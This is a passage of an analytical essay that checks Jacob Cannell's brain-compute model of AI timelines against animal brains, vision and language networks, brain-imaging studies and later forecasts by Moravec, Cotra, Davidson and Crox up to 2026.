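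Whales are harder to explain, because the long-finned pilot whale has about 3.7 × 10^10 neurons in its cortex, compared with 1.5 × 10^10 in a human, and Cannell conceded that it may have more synapses in total. He pointed out that it reaches sexual maturity "about 50% faster", which suggests a shorter period of learning. But if the whale has 2.5 times as many synapses and matures in half to two thirds of the time, its P by his formula is still between 1.2 and 1.7 times a human's.

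Cannell therefore needed his other two arguments. The first was that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. The second was that a large brain uses only a small share of a very large animal's energy, so evolution had less reason to make it efficient. Both are plausible, but neither is part of P. They imply that two brains with the same lifetime compute can differ enormously depending on what they learn from. This helps his case for language models, which train on the written record of human culture, but it weakens the claim that compute largely determines ability.

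### Testing the fit

Cannell called his earlier dates "postdictions", and most of them were. When he wrote, the windows for the roundworm and the bee had ended, and the one for the raven had two years left. Only the human window was a forecast of something clearly still to come. There had been no recognised event, such as a contest won by a bee-level machine, to check the earlier dates against, so he had to judge for himself which networks were as capable as which animals.

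He also chose the examples. He said he picked them "semi-randomly" by importance before making any calculations, but he added the Minecraft comparison in a later edit, according to a note in the essay. Choosing by importance also favors networks that succeeded. Large training runs that produced little are missing, and so is AlphaGo Zero, which used about two thirds as much compute as GPT-3 and could only play Go.

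Cannell thought P explained the ranking far better than any other simple measure he knew of. His six whole brains cannot show this, as the figures behind them make clear:

| Animal | Synapses | Seconds to maturity | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^4 | 10^5 | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^10 | 10^7 | 10^19 |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^12 | 10^8 | 2 × 10^22 |
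| Human | 2 × 10^14 | 10^9 | 10^25 |

The animals are in the same order in all three columns, so someone who thought intelligence depended only on the number of synapses, or only on the length of childhood, would rank them the same way. The raven and the cat have nearly the same number of synapses, so the raven ranks higher mostly because it grows more slowly.

The networks' order on the list also does not isolate the effect of compute, because those with more compute were mostly built later, with better designs and more data.

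Cannell was especially impressed by a second pattern, that a successful system's memory in bits is about as large as the data it learns from, and called it "a shockingly good fit". By his figures, the pattern holds for GPT-3 and the cat, but the bee and the lizard take in about 100 times as many bits as they can store, and the roundworm about 1,000 times as many. For several networks he gave both a compressed and an uncompressed figure, which makes a match easier to find. VPT's data ranges from slightly less than its memory to 200,000 times as much, depending on which figures one compares.

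When a reader asked what would count as evidence against the model, Cannell said that it predicted only a correlation between compute and ability. He thought even a weak correlation strongly supported the model because the model is so simple and there are so many possible examples. But few people doubt that more compute tends to go with more ability, and his forecast needed a much stronger claim. To date human-level AI to within six years, he also had to know how much compute it requires, and the list contains no human-level artificial system.

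### Ranking a Minecraft player against a cat

OpenAI trained VPT to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, by having it imitate 70,000 hours (about eight years) of video of people playing. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps. Cannell judged that VPT's intelligence was in many respects between a cat's and a raven's.

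Cannell originally wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who helped organise a Minecraft contest for AI systems, called this "wildly false". Shah argued that if it were true, somebody would almost certainly win the contest's Blue Sky award that year by adapting VPT. Cannell looked into the rules, put the chance at about 20 percent and withdrew the claim. He added that the claim also conflicted with his model, since VPT had used far less compute than a human brain. The correction was reasonable, but it shows that he used the model to help judge a system's capability, and judgements made that way cannot also serve as evidence for the model.

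The contest's results supported Shah. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describes how 63 teams built programs to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a village house. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance, and the organisers converted these choices into scores. The best team averaged 0.73, compared with 2.17 and 2.43 for two expert humans. A version of VPT that had only imitated people doing the four tasks scored −0.32, closer to a program that acted at random (−1.35) than to either human.

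The winning team also combined VPT, which it used to move around, with separate networks to spot animals and places for fences, and with handwritten rules to connect them. According to Milani and colleagues, every team's program could explore the world, and the programs differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. The organisers limited training to four days on one old graphics chip, so a larger effort might have done better. But the contest didn't compare VPT with cats, and Shah also rated VPT well below them.

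Cannell defended the comparison by imagining that researchers built a realistic game about being a cat and recorded video from cameras on real cats' heads. He thought VPT's method could learn to play the game at a cat's level with perhaps ten times as much compute, whereas a cat wired into Minecraft would probably never make diamond tools. Shah replied that simulated worlds vary much less than the real one, and that VPT might simply have memorised the most common human strategies. Cannell answered that many house cats see little outside one house and rely heavily on instincts such as chasing small objects. Another reader thought cats have a limited form of general intelligence, since they can learn commands and tricks, and that VPT's skill at Minecraft showed only narrow ability.

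Nobody has run Cannell's experiment, which would test only whether VPT can learn a cat's skills, not whether those skills are better evidence of intelligence than Minecraft skills. Such judgements can differ widely. One reader considered Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many different tasks, less capable than a typical lizard and much less capable than a raven. Cannell, who had not looked up Gato's training compute, placed it closer to a raven. In his table, a raven has 2,000 times as much compute as a lizard. That is 11 doublings, or five and a half years of progress if compute doubles every six months.

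After these exchanges, Cannell focused more on comparing networks with the brain regions that handle vision and language, whose jobs are more similar to those of the networks.

### Honey bees and image classifiers

Cannell thought his model improved on Moravec's and fitted the past much better than Cotra's. He argued that Cotra's neural-network formula implied that existing systems should be nowhere near primate vision. One reader doubted this and asked him to work out the numbers.

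If a bee's brain runs at about 10^10 FLOP/s, a comparable network under Cotra's method would run at ten times that, or 10^11 FLOP/s, and have about 3 × 10^9 parameters. With feedback every 32 seconds, training it would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is two million times Cannell's figure for a bee and nearly as much as GPT-3 used. By Cotra's formula, a bee-level network was affordable only around 2020, while by Cannell's it was affordable in 2012. Which formula is more accurate depends on when networks actually became as capable as bees.

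*how does bee learning compare with machine learning* makes the closest comparison available. Eleni Shor wrote it while she was an intern at Open Philanthropy and posted it as guicost. She wanted to check Cotra's remark that vision programs were about as capable as bees and used similar amounts of compute. She chose a task that scientists had given to both, which was learning to recognise a new category of picture from very few examples.

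The bee data came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then had to choose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. In training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. The researchers then tested the bees with new pictures, where the correct choice was a different picture from the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or plant stems. The bees were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Shor estimated that they saw each picture at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

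Shor compared the bees with a 2019 network that sorted 32-by-32-pixel pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8 percent of the time. She calculated that the bees' score would correspond to about 55 percent with five categories, though she thought the bees' pictures were somewhat harder to tell apart. She chose the least accurate network on a public list because its score was closest to the bees'.

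The network needed about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture. To estimate the bee's figure, Shor applied Carlsmith's method to a million neurons and a billion synapses, counted the third of the brain that handles most visual processing and learning, and assumed that a bee takes five seconds to decide:

4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 seconds = 2 × 10^10 FLOP.

The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much compute as the network. The 2021 debate lacked a measured conversion rate like this one, although the bee's compute alone is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction.

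Shah thought the comparison favoured the network. Its designers had built it for this one task, whereas a bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement. A bee might also recognise the right picture and still fly to another one. He guessed that a network able to transform the economy would need about a twentieth of the running compute of a human brain, rather than a thousandth. Shor's own conclusion was similarly cautious. Using her result directly in Cotra's model moved the median date from about 2050 to 2035, but she suggested moving it only to 2045. She also noted that the bees had learned only to match identical pictures, so unlike the network, they had to work out the categories without training.

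Her study supports Cannell's claim that networks had reached a bee's level at one visual task by 2019. It does not test his formula directly, because she compared the compute needed to recognise a picture, while he ranked systems by the compute needed to learn. His date was also for AI as capable as a whole bee, which can fly, find flowers and return to its hive. Cannell expected robots to lag because the chips that fit inside them are short of power and move data too slowly. He thought a working model of a bee's brain might come after AGI, because building one would make little money.

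## Checking the vision and language dates against brain regions

A whole brain is a poor comparison for a system that only recognises pictures or only writes text. Cannell's 2022 ranking therefore also includes two brain regions, the visual cortex of the owl monkey and the parts of the human cortex that handle language. He expected specialised systems to match a region some years before general AI matched a whole brain. He predicted that machines would see about as well as a honey bee around 2012 and reach a human level of vision or language around 2024, each give or take three years. In 2022 he thought these abilities had, if anything, arrived early.

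### Estimates for the regions

Cannell started from 10^25 operations, his figure for a human brain up to the age of thirty. He assumed that the language regions make up about a tenth of the brain, which gives them 10^24. An owl monkey's brain has about 1 percent of the capacity of a human brain and matures ten times as fast, and its visual cortex is again about a tenth of the whole. This gives

10^25 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10^21 operations.

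His table has no figure for the human visual cortex. If the visual cortex is also a tenth of the brain, as Moravec assumed in 1978, its figure is 10^24, the same as for the language regions.

All these figures use Cannell's maximum of 100 operations a second per synapse. At the average rate of about one spike a second, they fall a hundredfold, to 10^22 for each human region and 10^19 for the monkey's visual cortex. Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain gives 10^23 for a human region, between the average-rate figure of 10^22 and the maximum of 10^24.

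Cannell preferred the higher rate because networks also compute their silent connections. He later added that graphics chips can do arithmetic 100 to 1,000 times faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. They are therefore efficient only on large, dense blocks of arithmetic and gain little from skipping silent connections. The higher rate is best read as the computing rate needed to imitate a brain region on such chips, while the lower one counts only the signals the region processes.

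Thirty years of learning is also generous for language, since children speak fluently by the age of five. Using five years instead, or about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, would reduce both estimates for the language regions to about a sixth.

### Vision

The best match in vision is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures in 2021. Cannell put its training compute at 10^21 FLOP, the same as his figure for the monkey's visual cortex, and judged its vision to be better than the monkey's but worse than a person's.

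This match is less exact than it looks. CLIP's total was probably nearer 9 × 10^21 once the computation for adjusting its weights is included. If we count the monkey's synapses at their average rate, CLIP used 100 to 900 times as much compute as the monkey's visual cortex. Nobody has given CLIP and an owl monkey the same test, so the ranking of their abilities is also Cannell's estimate.

CLIP came more than eight years after AlexNet, the network that convinced most researchers to switch to deep learning. AlexNet took 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, which is 20,000 to two million times less than the two figures for the human visual cortex. ResNet-152, whose design beat the human error rate in 2015, took about 10^19 FLOP, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times less than those figures.

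Anyone who expected image recognition only once computers matched the human visual cortex would therefore have predicted it much too late. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of vision systems doubled every six months between 2009 and 2022. At that pace, a two-million-fold gap takes ten and a half years to close, which puts parity in 2023. The lower figure puts it around the end of 2019.

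Cannell could answer that his model fits these events. It predicts bee-level vision around 2012, and AlexNet had about as much training compute as a bee. He also estimated that classifying objects uses only about a tenth of the brain's vision neurons, so it may be right to compare a classifier with a tenth of the visual cortex. That lowers the target to between 10^21 and 10^23. CLIP reaches the bottom of this range, but AlexNet is still below it by a factor of at least 2,000.

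This answer fits what happened, but accepting it means dropping the claim that image recognition arrived when computers matched the corresponding part of the human brain. The 2012 breakthrough took only as much compute as an insect's brain. A forecaster would have had to know beforehand that this was enough to win an image-recognition contest, and Cannell's formula doesn't specify which abilities come with a given amount of compute.

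It is also hard to say when vision systems reached the higher figure, 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training ViT-G/14, a Google vision network of June 2021, took 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is past the lower figure. After that, companies put their largest budgets into language. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, 69 of them language models. Only one vision model that does not generate images, Google's ViT-22B, was near the largest training runs of the time. GPT-4 accepts pictures and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but according to Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*, its vision component probably accounted for much less of the compute than text did. Whether vision had reached 10^24 FLOP by then therefore depends on whether training on text counts.

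### Language

The language comparison is much closer. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of Cannell's figure for the language regions, and training Chinchilla took about 60 percent of Cannell's figure. These differences are small for estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Counting synapses at their average rate changes the result from slightly below parity to well above it. The regional figure becomes 10^22, and GPT-3 used 30 times that. On Carlsmith's estimate, GPT-3 used three times the regional figure.

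Language models passed the lower figure, 10^22 FLOP, in late 2019 or early 2020. RoBERTa Large, which Facebook and the University of Washington released in July 2019, took 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and Rahman and colleagues report that Google's Meena became the first language model above 10^23 in 2020. Language models passed the higher figure, 10^24 FLOP, between October 2021 and April 2022. Epoch AI puts Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, released in October 2021, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP and Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, at 2.5 × 10^24.

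The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the dates are only about two years apart, because compute for language models was growing fast. The table shows how long a hundredfold increase takes at each of the rates that Sevilla and colleagues measured.

| Systems | Doubling time | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All systems before 2010 | 21.3 months | 11.8 years |
| Largest models, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 5.5 years |
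| Vision, 2009 to 2022 | 6.0 months | 3.3 years |
| Language, 2009 to 2022 | 4.8 months | 2.7 years |

Rapid growth in training compute also makes a correct date much weaker evidence that the estimate of the brain's compute was right. OpenAI trained GPT-1 with 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP in 2018, and Google trained PaLM with more than 10^24 FLOP less than four years later. Two people whose estimates for the language regions differed by a factor of 10,000 could therefore have predicted dates within four years of each other. GPT-3 appeared in the middle of this period, so almost any estimate in that range would have seemed consistent with its date.

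The same fast growth makes vision a more serious problem for the method. When compute doubles every six months, an error of seven to ten years corresponds to a factor of 20,000 to two million in compute.

### Running compute

The comparison comes out differently for running compute. Each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes two operations per token, so the model needs

2 × (1.75 × 10^11) = 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

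At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, GPT-3 runs at 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Cannell's range for the whole brain is 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, depending on how one counts silent synapses. The language regions' share is a tenth of that, or 10^13 to 10^15, so GPT-3 falls short of them by a factor of about 3 to 300.

AI Impacts reports another estimate that supports the low end of this range. In 2018 Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the parts of the nervous system that do similar jobs. He concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s, which would put a tenth of it below 10^14. GPT-3's computing power would then be at most about 30 times below that of the language regions.

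The table below gives each system's compute as a fraction of the corresponding human brain region's. The figures for the vision networks are based on an assumed rate of ten pictures a second, which is what Moravec used for the eye.

| System | Training compute, maximum rate | Training compute, average rate | Running compute, maximum rate | Running compute, average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1/100,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 | 1/100 |
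| CLIP | 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 1/10 to about 1 | 1/1,000 | 1/10 |
| GPT-3 | 1/3 | 30 | 1/300 | 1/3 |

Relative to the brain, GPT-3's training compute is about 90 times higher than its running compute, whatever firing rate is assumed. At ten tokens a second, GPT-3 would need about 950 years to read its training text once, roughly 30 times the 30 years Cannell assumed for the brain. Training also takes three times as much compute per token as running, which brings the factor to 90. GPT-3 therefore approached the brain's lifetime compute by learning from far more text, although it does much less computation per second than the language regions.

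This matters for dating because the hardware to run such a system existed before anybody trained one. A single V100 chip, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, is in the middle of the range for the language regions, and Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 FLOP/s by 2005. A forecast based on the compute needed to run the system and the speed of the fastest computer would have put language models about fifteen years too early, while one based on training compute comes close to the right date. This supports Cannell's choice of training compute, although he made it after GPT-3 had appeared.

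### A child's words and a model's tokens

A model that reads for the equivalent of 950 years learns language very differently from a person. Children learn their first language from fewer than 100 million words. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words, more than 2,000 times as many. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Compute-intensive models*. That is over 100,000 times what a child needs.

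Cannell used a larger figure for people, estimating that the brain's language regions process about 3 billion words by the age of thirty, counting speech, reading and inner monologue. That is about 6 billion tokens, or a fiftieth of GPT-3's training text.

He also thought this might be unrealistically low, because the language regions receive signals from many other parts of the brain as well as words. A child who hears the word "dog" while looking at one, for example, receives information that GPT-3 never had. His estimate of the regions' data runs from 6 × 10^10 bits for words alone to 10^15 bits for everything. By his count, GPT-3's text comes to about 5 × 10^12 bits, so the model had anywhere from about 80 times as much data as the language regions to 200 times less. That range is too wide to tell whether a model and a brain that used the same compute also had similar amounts of data.

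The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, offers more direct evidence. Entrants train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words. In the first year, the winning entries scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Much of the gap in data is therefore avoidable for grammar and simple comprehension, which the tests emphasise. The results do not show that 100 million words would be enough for everything GPT-3 can do, such as translating or recalling facts.

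The organisers' report on the 2024 round found a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its average score, even though all entrants worked under strict limits on text. Entrants can use more compute by training a larger network or by going over the same text more often, so compute can partly make up for missing data. This gives some support to Cannell's view that total compute matters most. The 2024 round also included a track for models that learned from both pictures and words, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. The extra information that children get from seeing the world may be important, but these researchers had not yet found a good way to use it.

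### Language models and the brain's language network

Comparing a machine with a brain region also assumes that the two do the same job. Cannell supported this assumption for language with brain-imaging studies, in which researchers compare a language model's internal activity with the brain activity of a person reading or hearing the same text.

*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes the usual method. People read or listen to a text while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in their brains as a sign of neural activity. Researchers give the same text to a model and record its internal activity as numbers. They fit a linear formula on part of the data to predict the brain's responses from these numbers, then test it on the rest. The paper uses recordings from three people who listened to stories, 49 who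 followed *The Little Prince*, and ten who read short passages one sentence at a time.

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that the best models could predict nearly all the explainable variance in people's brain responses to sentences. Explainable variance is only the part of the response that is consistent enough for any model to predict. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) used recordings from 102 people reading isolated sentences and similarly found that how well a model matched the brain depended mainly on how well it could predict words from their context.

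These results make the language regions a much better comparison for GPT-3 than a cat is for a Minecraft player. But they do not support a threshold at the point where a model's computing power matches that of the regions. One of the best models in the 2021 study was GPT-2, which took a few times 10^21 FLOP to train. That is below the lower figure for the language regions and a few hundred times below the higher one. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) finds that models with 3 billion parameters are large enough to predict fMRI responses to stories and to reconstruct coherent text from the recordings. At ten tokens a second, such a model uses 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s, at least 150 times less than the language regions.

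Larger models seem to match the brain better, though part of this may come from the method. A larger model gives the linear formula more numbers, so the formula can fit the recordings better even if the model has not learned anything more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews a study that controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed. Another study in the review found that specific properties of language contribute to the match, so it is not purely an effect of size.

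*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites further results that make the match hard to interpret. Untrained models already resemble the brain to some extent, although training improves the match. One study found that the match improves with model size until the model reaches about human-level competence in language, then levels off. One would expect this if the language regions do a limited job that models can finish learning. The plateau also means that brain recordings cannot measure how far later models exceed that level.

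A good match to the brain also may not be necessary for predicting words. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes training two versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, one to match brain recordings less well and the other to keep its match. With recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the first version matched the brain significantly less well for six participants, but the two versions did not differ significantly in language modelling. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) likewise argues that good prediction scores are not enough to show that a model and a brain are aligned.

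There is better evidence that both brains and language models have parts specialised for language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the human language network. It cites a study that ran 18 language models through the test neuroscientists use to find a person's language regions. The test picked out particular units in each model. Disabling these units damaged the model's language far more than disabling random units did, and the units matched the human language network more closely than random ones.

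The same paper emphasises that the language network is only part of the mind. Language models are good at the rules and patterns of language but uneven at using it to get things done. Cannell made a similar point about GPT-3 in 2022, arguing that its memory and reasoning were weak because those abilities depend on other brain regions, such as the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. A tenth of the brain is thus a reasonable comparison for grammar and understanding sentences, but too small for much of what people find impressive in GPT-3, such as its knowledge of facts and simple arithmetic.

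### Whether brain and chip operations are comparable

All these comparisons divide a machine's FLOP by a brain's synaptic operations. One of Cannell's critics argued in an online exchange that the two quantities cannot be compared. A chip that performs a million FLOP/s can take any million pairs of numbers and add or multiply them in a second. The number of synaptic operations in a brain doesn't imply any similar ability. By that standard, a person who needs several minutes to multiply two decimal numbers performs fewer than 0.01 FLOP/s.

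The critic accepted that one can compare brains and computers on a task both can do, such as recognising images or playing a board game, though the answer will differ from task to task. For a task no machine can do yet, there is nothing to measure, and any figure is a guess about software nobody has written. The critic thought Carlsmith had been careful about this, because he estimated what a machine would need and did not claim to measure how much computation the brain performs.

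Cannell replied that neural networks use floating-point arithmetic to simulate large numbers of connections, which is much closer to what a brain does than multiplying arbitrary numbers. Chip designers had also moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, which are closer to the low precision of synapses. In his view, a brain can perform roughly 10^15 synaptic operations a second, and an Nvidia A100 chip can perform about as many low-precision operations. How well either one uses this capacity is a separate question about software.

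The critic was not persuaded, because a programmer can make a chip perform almost any calculation, whereas a brain's connections are suited to particular ones. Cannell answered that brains rearrange themselves by growing and shrinking synapses, while a chip cannot change its wiring.

Cannell's reply is reasonable for neural networks, because their basic operation resembles a synapse's. But separating capacity from software does not establish how much machine compute is needed to replace a given brain region, a question the 2021 debate also left unanswered.

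The regional figures can test whether one conversion rate works for both vision and language, even if the rate is unknown. The human visual cortex and the language regions have the same estimated compute, so any error in the firing rate or in the value of a synaptic operation affects both estimates equally. If one rate applied to both, vision and language systems of similar ability should have used similar amounts of training compute.

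Whether the vision and language dates fit the method depends on which vision system one considers equivalent to GPT-3. GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet and 30,000 times as much as ResNet-152, but only 30 to 300 times as much as CLIP. If compute doubles every six months, the difference from AlexNet corresponds to nearly ten years and the difference from CLIP to two and a half to four. The method looks fairly accurate if CLIP is the vision milestone and badly wrong if AlexNet is, and it gives a forecaster no way to choose between them in advance.

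## How the forecasts stood up from 2023 to 2026

### Hardware

In 1998 Moravec forecast that a computer costing about $1,000 would perform 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card, at $999. Its peak speed is 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s on standard 32-bit numbers and more than 10^14 on the 16-bit numbers that neural networks often use. By this comparison, Moravec's forecast was right to within a factor of two.

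The difference between instructions and FLOP matters here, though. A graphics card approaches its peak only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, whereas Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose processor. A desktop processor with 16 cores, running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing three instructions per cycle in each core, performs 2.4 × 10^11 instructions a second, which is about 400 times too slow. The card is probably the fairer comparison, because vision programs and neural networks consist mostly of repetitive arithmetic. Moravec's forecast missed more clearly on memory. He thought a brain-sized computer would need 100 million megabytes, and the RTX 5080 has 16,000, about 6,000 times less.

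Kurzweil's cheap computer is further off, because his forecast required 10^16 operations a second by the late 2020s, which is 100 to 180 times what the card can do. Much of that gap comes from the high neuron firing rates he assumed when estimating the brain's computing power. If speed per dollar doubles every two years, the computer will arrive around 2040.

For training compute, the comparison depends on whose lifetime figure one uses:

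| Estimate of a human lifetime | FLOP | Model that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's speed for 30 years | 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| Carlsmith's speed for 30 years | 10^24 | PaLM, 2022 |
| Cannell's figure | 10^25 | GPT-4, 2023 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, before adjustment | 10^27 | none by early 2025 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after adjustment | 10^28 | none by early 2025 |

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice Cannell's figure, and training Grok 3 took more than 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they passed 10^27 FLOP in the summer of 2026.

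A $1,000 card running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need over 6,000 years to train GPT-4. In a comment on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says Moravec's forecast failed because Moravec did not understand how much more compute training takes than running. That is a little unfair, since Moravec expected the learning to be done by factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's. But that ratio was too low, because a factory computer would have to be about 26,000 times as fast as the card to train GPT-4 in three months.

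### Abilities

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures each system's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software and research engineering. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, the first model known to have passed Cannell's figure for a human lifetime, at only 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, which is about the longest horizon METR trusts its current tasks to measure.

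Progress on abstract problems has also been quick. A contributor to the discussion on Astral Codex Ten recalled that in three years AI had gone from failing to count to ten reliably to winning mathematics competitions. Another said that language models at first solve at most a tenth of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a visual test that people find easy. Developers then work on the puzzles until their models solve about 80 percent, and François Chollet, who created the test, responds with a new version on which the models again score near the bottom. By this account, Chollet will consider general AI achieved when he can no longer create such a version.

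Performance is also uneven on ordinary work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and the trouble AI systems still have running a business among the year's evidence.

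AI abilities have arrived in nearly the reverse of the order Moravec predicted. He expected robots that do simple chores by 2010 and a machine that reasons abstractly only around 2040. Homes in 2010 had robot vacuum cleaners but no general-purpose robot. By 2026 machines could win mathematics competitions, but no common household robot could tidy a kitchen.

This result counts against any method that ranks abilities by brain size. Lizards and mice move around with brains a tiny fraction of the size of a human's, so by that method AI should have matched their skills first. Cannell's explanations, that robots lack powerful chips and that language models can learn from the whole written record, are reasonable. But if they are right, the date of a milestone depends on data and on where the chips are, and neither can be worked out from a count of synapses.

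Cannell forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, and that period has not ended. As he expected, the first projects to pass 10^25 FLOP have not reached human-level AI.

### Davidson's extension of Cotra's model

Most of the argument since 2023 has been about Cotra's report. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept her distribution for the compute that training requires but dropped her assumption that people improve chips and algorithms at a fixed pace. In his model, AI systems speed up that progress as they become able to do more of the work.

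He measured the remaining distance as the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

If only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks lengthened this to 12 years. Including partly capable AI's help with research, and the extra money it attracts, shortened it to five. When Davidson sampled the uncertain inputs at random, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than ten months and another tenth more than 12 years. In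 Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared this kind of progress to the face of Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

The median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks moved from 2053 to 2043, partly because of faster research. Davidson also allowed larger budgets than Cotra had and included the possibility that developers could automate work sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run AI. He left out data shortages and delays between building a system and using it, both of which would make the date later.

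### Crox's review

John Crox made two changes to Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). The public version of the model predicted that AI would be able to do every task in the economy in about 2040.

The growth rates came first. His footnotes give Davidson's original settings, so one can recompute them. World output grows 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19 percent, and the share of chips used for the largest training run grows 55 percent. Multiplying these gives

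1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 = 1.9 times as much physical compute a year.

Research inputs for software grow 18 percent a year, and each doubling of inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.18^1.25, or 1.23, each year. The product is 2.3. Slow improvement in chips and a growing population bring it close to the 2.5 that Crox reports. Epoch AI had measured growth of four to five times a year in physical compute and about three times a year in algorithmic efficiency, and Crox used a combined figure of about 12.

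He describes this as roughly five times faster, which is the ratio between the yearly multiples but exaggerates the effect on dates. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years with growth of 2.5 times a year and 3.7 years with growth of 12 times a year, so progress is 2.7 times as fast.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement for full automation from Davidson's central figure of 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a drop of nearly four orders of magnitude. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, and used Davidson's gap to work out how much more full automation would take.

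| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's public version | 2040 |
| With faster growth only | late 2034 |
| With the lower requirement only | 2032 |
| With both | late 2028 |
| Crox's three scenarios (growth slows in all but the earliest) | 2026 to 2035, mean 2030 |

The lower requirement moves the date more than the growth rates do, but it is much less well supported. Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to ground in data. He cited a METR test in which two 2024 systems scored about as well on research engineering as people who had worked for four hours, but the test did not measure what share of a job the systems could do. The lower requirement is also based on what existing systems can do and a guess about how much harder the rest is, so the calculation no longer uses the brain.

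### Why Cotra's median looks late

Nobody has built transformative AI, so the forecast of 2052 is late only compared with other forecasts. In February 2026, Alexander judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most people in the field expected general AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He asked what had gone wrong with the model, given that its assumptions had mostly held up.

Alexander blamed the forecast's error on its assumption about algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200 percent. She had written that she had done "very little research" on this input. Alexander thought she was close on budgets and chip prices. He also said that Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, but those numbers alone gave late 2034, and Crox got 2030 after making a second change.

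Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6 times a year, when it really improved 10.7 times. The 3.6 seems to be a slip, because he gives the same number for the growth of physical compute in Epoch AI's data. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that budgets would double every two years and chip prices would halve every two and a half, so the total is

1.4 (budgets) × 1.3 (chip prices) × 1.3 (algorithms) = 2.4 times a year.

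10.7 is 4.5 times 2.4. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 of that gap, and physical compute (1.8 times a year against 3.6) accounts for a factor of 2.0. On this comparison, the forecast for physical compute was nearly as far off as the forecast for algorithms.

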